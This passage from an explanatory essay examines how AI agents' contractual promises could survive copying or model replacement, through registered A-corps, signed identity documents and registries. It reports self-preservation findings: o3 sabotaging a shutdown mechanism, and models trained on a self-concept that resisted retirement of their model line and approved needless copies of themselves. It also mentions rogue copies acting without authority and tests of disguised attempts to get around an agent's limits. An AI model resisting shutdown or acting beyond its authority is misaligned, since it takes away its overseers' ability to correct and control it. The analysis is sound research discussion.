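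Zhao and Zhao reached a similar conclusion from an engineering problem. If someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same identifier, so it can't show which one is in charge. Their system keeps a separate record of which copy has authority, and cooperating software rejects instructions from the other. The system can't stop a rogue copy that has its own working passwords. The mill would have the same problem if the table company's copy kept sending orders after the plan gave the contract to the chair company.

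The symmetry result is modest, and Shkrob acknowledges that it follows directly from the definition of a structural rule. Exact symmetry also requires the copies' later histories to match, which they won't once the copies receive different emails, so an operator will nearly always be able to find some difference. But the result does show that even a close study of the weights can't reveal which of two identical copies is the real party to a deal.

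Choosing successors one copy at a time can fail even when the copies are easy to tell apart. Suppose the furniture maker has three copies of its agent and owes one promise to each of three suppliers. The first promise could pass to copy A or B, the second to B or C, and the third to A or C. If each copy must be either a successor for all purposes or not a successor at all, there is no way to give every promise exactly one successor. Recognizing only A leaves the second promise without a successor, while recognizing A and B gives the first promise two. The furniture maker can avoid this by assigning the promises one by one, as Yugoslavia's successors did with the embassies.

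## Proposals to attach promises to a registered entity instead of a model

Assigning promises to copies one by one works only if someone keeps a record of the assignments and the record outlasts the copies. Three proposals from 2026 would keep that record outside the model. The most ambitious would create a new kind of company to make the promises.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which would be a legal person like any other company but run by AIs for its human owners. The owners would have to identify themselves when they registered it, and any sale of their stake would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

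A court decides whether an ordinary company has acted by asking which people had authority to act for it. That question is hard to answer about AIs that copy themselves and vanish, so an A-corp would act through a digital certificate instead. Its owners would give an AI manager a private key, a secret code for signing messages with a signature that outsiders can check. Only messages with a valid signature would legally count as the A-corp's acts, and they would bind it.

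The manager could also issue tokens, which carry narrower powers. Suppose the furniture maker's owners register an A-corp to buy its timber. The manager could use tokens to let one copy of the agent spend $20,000 a month at the sawmill and let the other copy only read messages. The mill's computer would check each order against a national registry in well under a second. Only one copy could then place the July order, and nobody would have to decide which copy was the original agent's successor.

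Arbel and colleagues would treat everything an AI did under an A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp therefore could not get out of a deal by blaming a rogue copy, whereas a company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the scope of their job.

The promise to the mill would still hold after the model was replaced, because the A-corp made the promise and would remain on the register, just as a company does when it replaces its staff.

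The furniture maker already has this property, however, and an A-corp could be a worse debtor. Arbel and colleagues would give its owners limited liability by default. If the A-corp bought timber on the furniture maker's behalf, agency law would still bind the furniture maker. If it bought timber for itself and resold it, the mill would be selling to a company that might have only a few weeks' cash instead of one with a workshop. In return, it would know in January that the agent had authority to promise $480,000 of orders.

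Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check the AI's credentials beforehand, and some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AIs that deal with the public to act through A-corps, and require businesses to verify them, much as banks verify customers. This would take less legal change than it might seem, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognize organizations governed by software.

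### Would AIs guard the money?

Registration alone wouldn't make a changing group of AIs behave consistently, but Arbel and colleagues expect that owning property would. An AI needs resources to pursue almost any goal, and it needs computing power to run at all. If the A-corp owns both, a manager that gives full control to an AI with different goals may lose everything. Courts would not reverse the loss, because the signatures were valid. The manager therefore has a reason to share broad powers only with AIs that share its goals.

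In an example from the A-corp proposal, one copy of a model is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the key. It might let the Copenhagen copy research cars to the airport, then book one, and give it more powers as it proved reliable. In return, it could let the Copenhagen copy use some of the A-corp's resources for its own purposes.

Some managers would choose badly, and their A-corps would run out of money and stop operating, while better-organized ones would survive. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act like single agents with stable goals, so that the threat of damages would influence them.

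One objection is that penalties work on people through fear and pain, which AIs may lack. Arbel and colleagues reply that penalties only need to change an AI's behavior, and they have put a simulation online in which language models respond to different legal penalties. Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it was rich enough to do serious harm. They answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp keeps those resources where courts can seize them. This only partly answers the objection, because an AI planning to harm people could move the assets first. Arbel and colleagues also address the worry that A-corps might come to own much of the economy, replying that governments could tax them and limit their size.

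The claim that AIs would guard an A-corp's assets rests more on argument than on evidence. The simulation shows models reacting to payoffs, which is much easier than protecting a bank balance for two years. Arbel and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. But o3 was keeping itself running, so the experiment did not test whether an AI would protect a company's money.

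The argument also depends on managers whose goals last as long as their promises. An AI told to cut this quarter's timber bill has little reason to set aside money for damages next year. Even a patient manager may profit from breaking a promise if the A-corp can't pay the full damages, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the A-corp has $30,000 and could save $50,000 by showing the mill's quotes to competitors, which would cost the mill $200,000. If it spends the savings before a court rules, the mill can collect only the $30,000, so the A-corp comes out $20,000 ahead. Selection might eventually remove such A-corps, but only after they had left creditors unpaid.

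The manager also can't protect the money from the owners. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner with different aims might take all the assets as dividends and wind up the A-corp. They think the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to keep it running and let its AIs spend a share on their own goals.

### Recording the agent instead

Two other designs leave obligations with an existing person or company and define the agent's identity in a declared record. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that keep learning after delivery, so a version number soon stops describing them. Each robot would have a document listing its purpose, prohibitions, authority and skills, the bodies it may occupy, and who may update it. Its public identity would be a hash of that document, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text.

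The robot could learn new skills within those limits without changing the code. Wider authority, a new body or a new model supplier would need the operator's digital signature, and a new code would appear on a public record. A separate program would check what each action does before allowing it. In a software test with 32 disguised attempts to get around the limits, a checker that looked only at the names of actions let 75% through, while one that traced what each action touched let none through. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee holds only if the actions are simple enough to trace.

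The furniture maker could list a ban on sharing the mill's quotes among the prohibitions, and the mill could watch for a new code. But only the operator signs changes, so the furniture maker could remove the ban without the mill's consent. Qin and colleagues leave open who should govern the operator. The checker only blocks actions, so it can't make the agent place an order. And a supplier could still secretly replace the model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers to Qin and colleagues' 24 test questions, so that test could not have revealed a swap.

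The design that Blycha and colleagues set out in November 2026 gives the counterparty more control. A register entry would tie each agent to a legal person responsible for it, and software running alongside the agent would check before each action that the running system still matched its declared state. The agent's credentials would show whether its model was fixed, changed in recorded versions, or was backed only by the provider's assurance. The mill could insist on a fixed model before it sent any quotes.

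Two companies would write their contract in ordinary language and add clauses that software can check. The registry would fix the version of the contract that both sides' software must use, so a furniture maker, for example, could not quietly rewrite a promise of secrecy. Each copy of an agent would need its own entry in the registry and could never have wider authority than the original. The record would remain even if an agent existed for only thirty seconds.

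Blycha and colleagues leave testing the system to future work. They report another study by Kereopa-Yorke, this one with Praino, in which external rules improved the public-sector advice of all four leading models tested, across about 12,600 answers. Neither this study nor the ten-model study involved promises between companies.

| | A-corp | Signed document | Register entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the mill | The A-corp, or the furniture maker if the A-corp acts for it | The operator | The legal person tied to the entry |
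| Sign of a new model | None required | A new public code, if the operator declares a new supplier | A mismatch with the declared state, if the model was fixed |
| Who can change the promise | The A-corp and the mill, by a new contract | The operator can remove it from the document, though not from the contract | Both companies, by a new contract |

### Whether a new model acts on the record

A new model may not act on a promise even if a record preserves it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested how faithfully models follow a declared identity. They invented 16 identities, each with a name, a "parent" identity, a mission, ranked values and rules for updates. They installed each identity in three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) and asked each combination 32 questions, which produced 1,536 answers.

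When asked directly, the models named the parent in all 48 combinations. When asked for a four-sentence self-description that included where the agent came from, they named the parent in only one of 48. In a follow-up with eight identities, explicitly asking for the agent's name, its parent and its name for its collaborator raised the number of descriptions that included all three from zero to seven.

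Some models also applied the same record better than others. On questions about applying the declared values and working habits, Luna and Terra scored about 56% and 57% on the first eight identities, while Sol scored about 80%. Another AI model graded these answers, and a different grader's overall average was 12.5 percentage points lower, so the exact scores are uncertain.

These results suggest that an agent might confirm its promise correctly if the mill asked, but fail to consider it when writing to a competitor. Zhao and Zhao did not test that. They compared fresh installations and never replaced the model inside a working agent, so nobody can infer from the study how many commitments would survive a replacement.

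### Whether a model treats its successor as itself

A new model might keep an old promise more reliably if it treated the promise as its own. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) studied a related question, what a model counts as "I". They trained five open-weight models to identify with their weights, running process, model family, goal or preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short questions and answers about what it was, which contained no wishes or instructions. They then gave the models multiple-choice scenarios, usually 64 times each.

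| What the model identified with | Called an identical copy "me" | Accepted replacement by that copy | Accepted replacement by an unrelated model | Chose to train a successor as its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 4% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 48% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 44% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 43% |
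| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 10% |

Models without the extra training almost never treated even an exact copy as themselves, and 96% of the time they chose a successor that was a separate individual and followed the operator. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a new model will regard its predecessor's promises as its own. Hao and Ho did not ask the models about promises, or ask them directly whether a successor was "me". The models also chose in hypothetical scenarios, and those choices may not predict what a model would do with real control.

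Training a model to identify with its successors might make its promises more reliable, but it had worrying side effects. Models that identified with their family were 27 percentage points more likely than untrained ones to reject a plan to retire the whole model line. The four groups that could count copies as themselves approved an unnecessary copy of their own deployment 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 15% for the untrained models.

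The same risk applies to A-corps. Arbel and colleagues suggest training AIs as parts of an A-corp, which could lead them to treat it as the "I" in their goals. If this worked like the training in Hao and Ho's experiment, the AIs might guard the A-corp's money more carefully but also resist a court order to close it.

### When the entity itself changes

Registering an entity solves the problem of a changing model, but the entity's owners and manager can change too. If the owners sell their stake in the A-corp, it still owes the mill, as a company does after a share sale. The public record would give the mill better notice of the sale than it usually gets, but the new owners could install a different manager the next day.

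The A-corp could instead sell its accounts, memory and model to another A-corp for cash. The mill's contract would normally stay with the seller. Under the Nello ruling, the buyer would not become liable just because exactly the same AIs ran both A-corps; there would also have to be some common ownership. AIs can't own shares in an A-corp, so they could all move to a new one without creating any common ownership. Even in Pennsylvania, an AI's permission to spend some of the buyer's money probably wouldn't count as ownership, just as the executive contract in *Campbell* didn't.

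Registration would help when the same people owned both A-corps, because the mill could find their names without a long investigation. It would help less against an owner who used relatives, as in *Lavelle*, or against a secret transfer of control. Anyone who obtained the private key could sign for the A-corp while the register still showed the old owners. Qin and colleagues' design has the same weakness, since a buyer who held the operator's key could sign away the ban on sharing quotes.

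Owners could also split an A-corp, as Johnson & Johnson split its consumer business, and leave the timber contract in the half without money. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage owners from creating A-corps in large numbers, but a $480,000 contract could easily justify paying for one more. When an A-corp has too little capital or hides a fraud, Arbel and colleagues would rely on courts to make the owners pay. The mill would then have to argue about whether the owners had left enough money behind, much as creditors do now.

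A registry could prevent some of this by refusing to let an A-corp close, split or pay dividends while it had outstanding promises, unless the counterparty agreed or the owners left a deposit. The contracts that Blycha and colleagues propose could already require a guarantee, money held by a third party, or insurance. A $40,000 deposit would cover two months of the mill's orders even if the A-corp disappeared. But an A-corp with hundreds of suppliers would need a lot of idle cash to protect them all this way, and small businesses might not be able to afford an A-corp.
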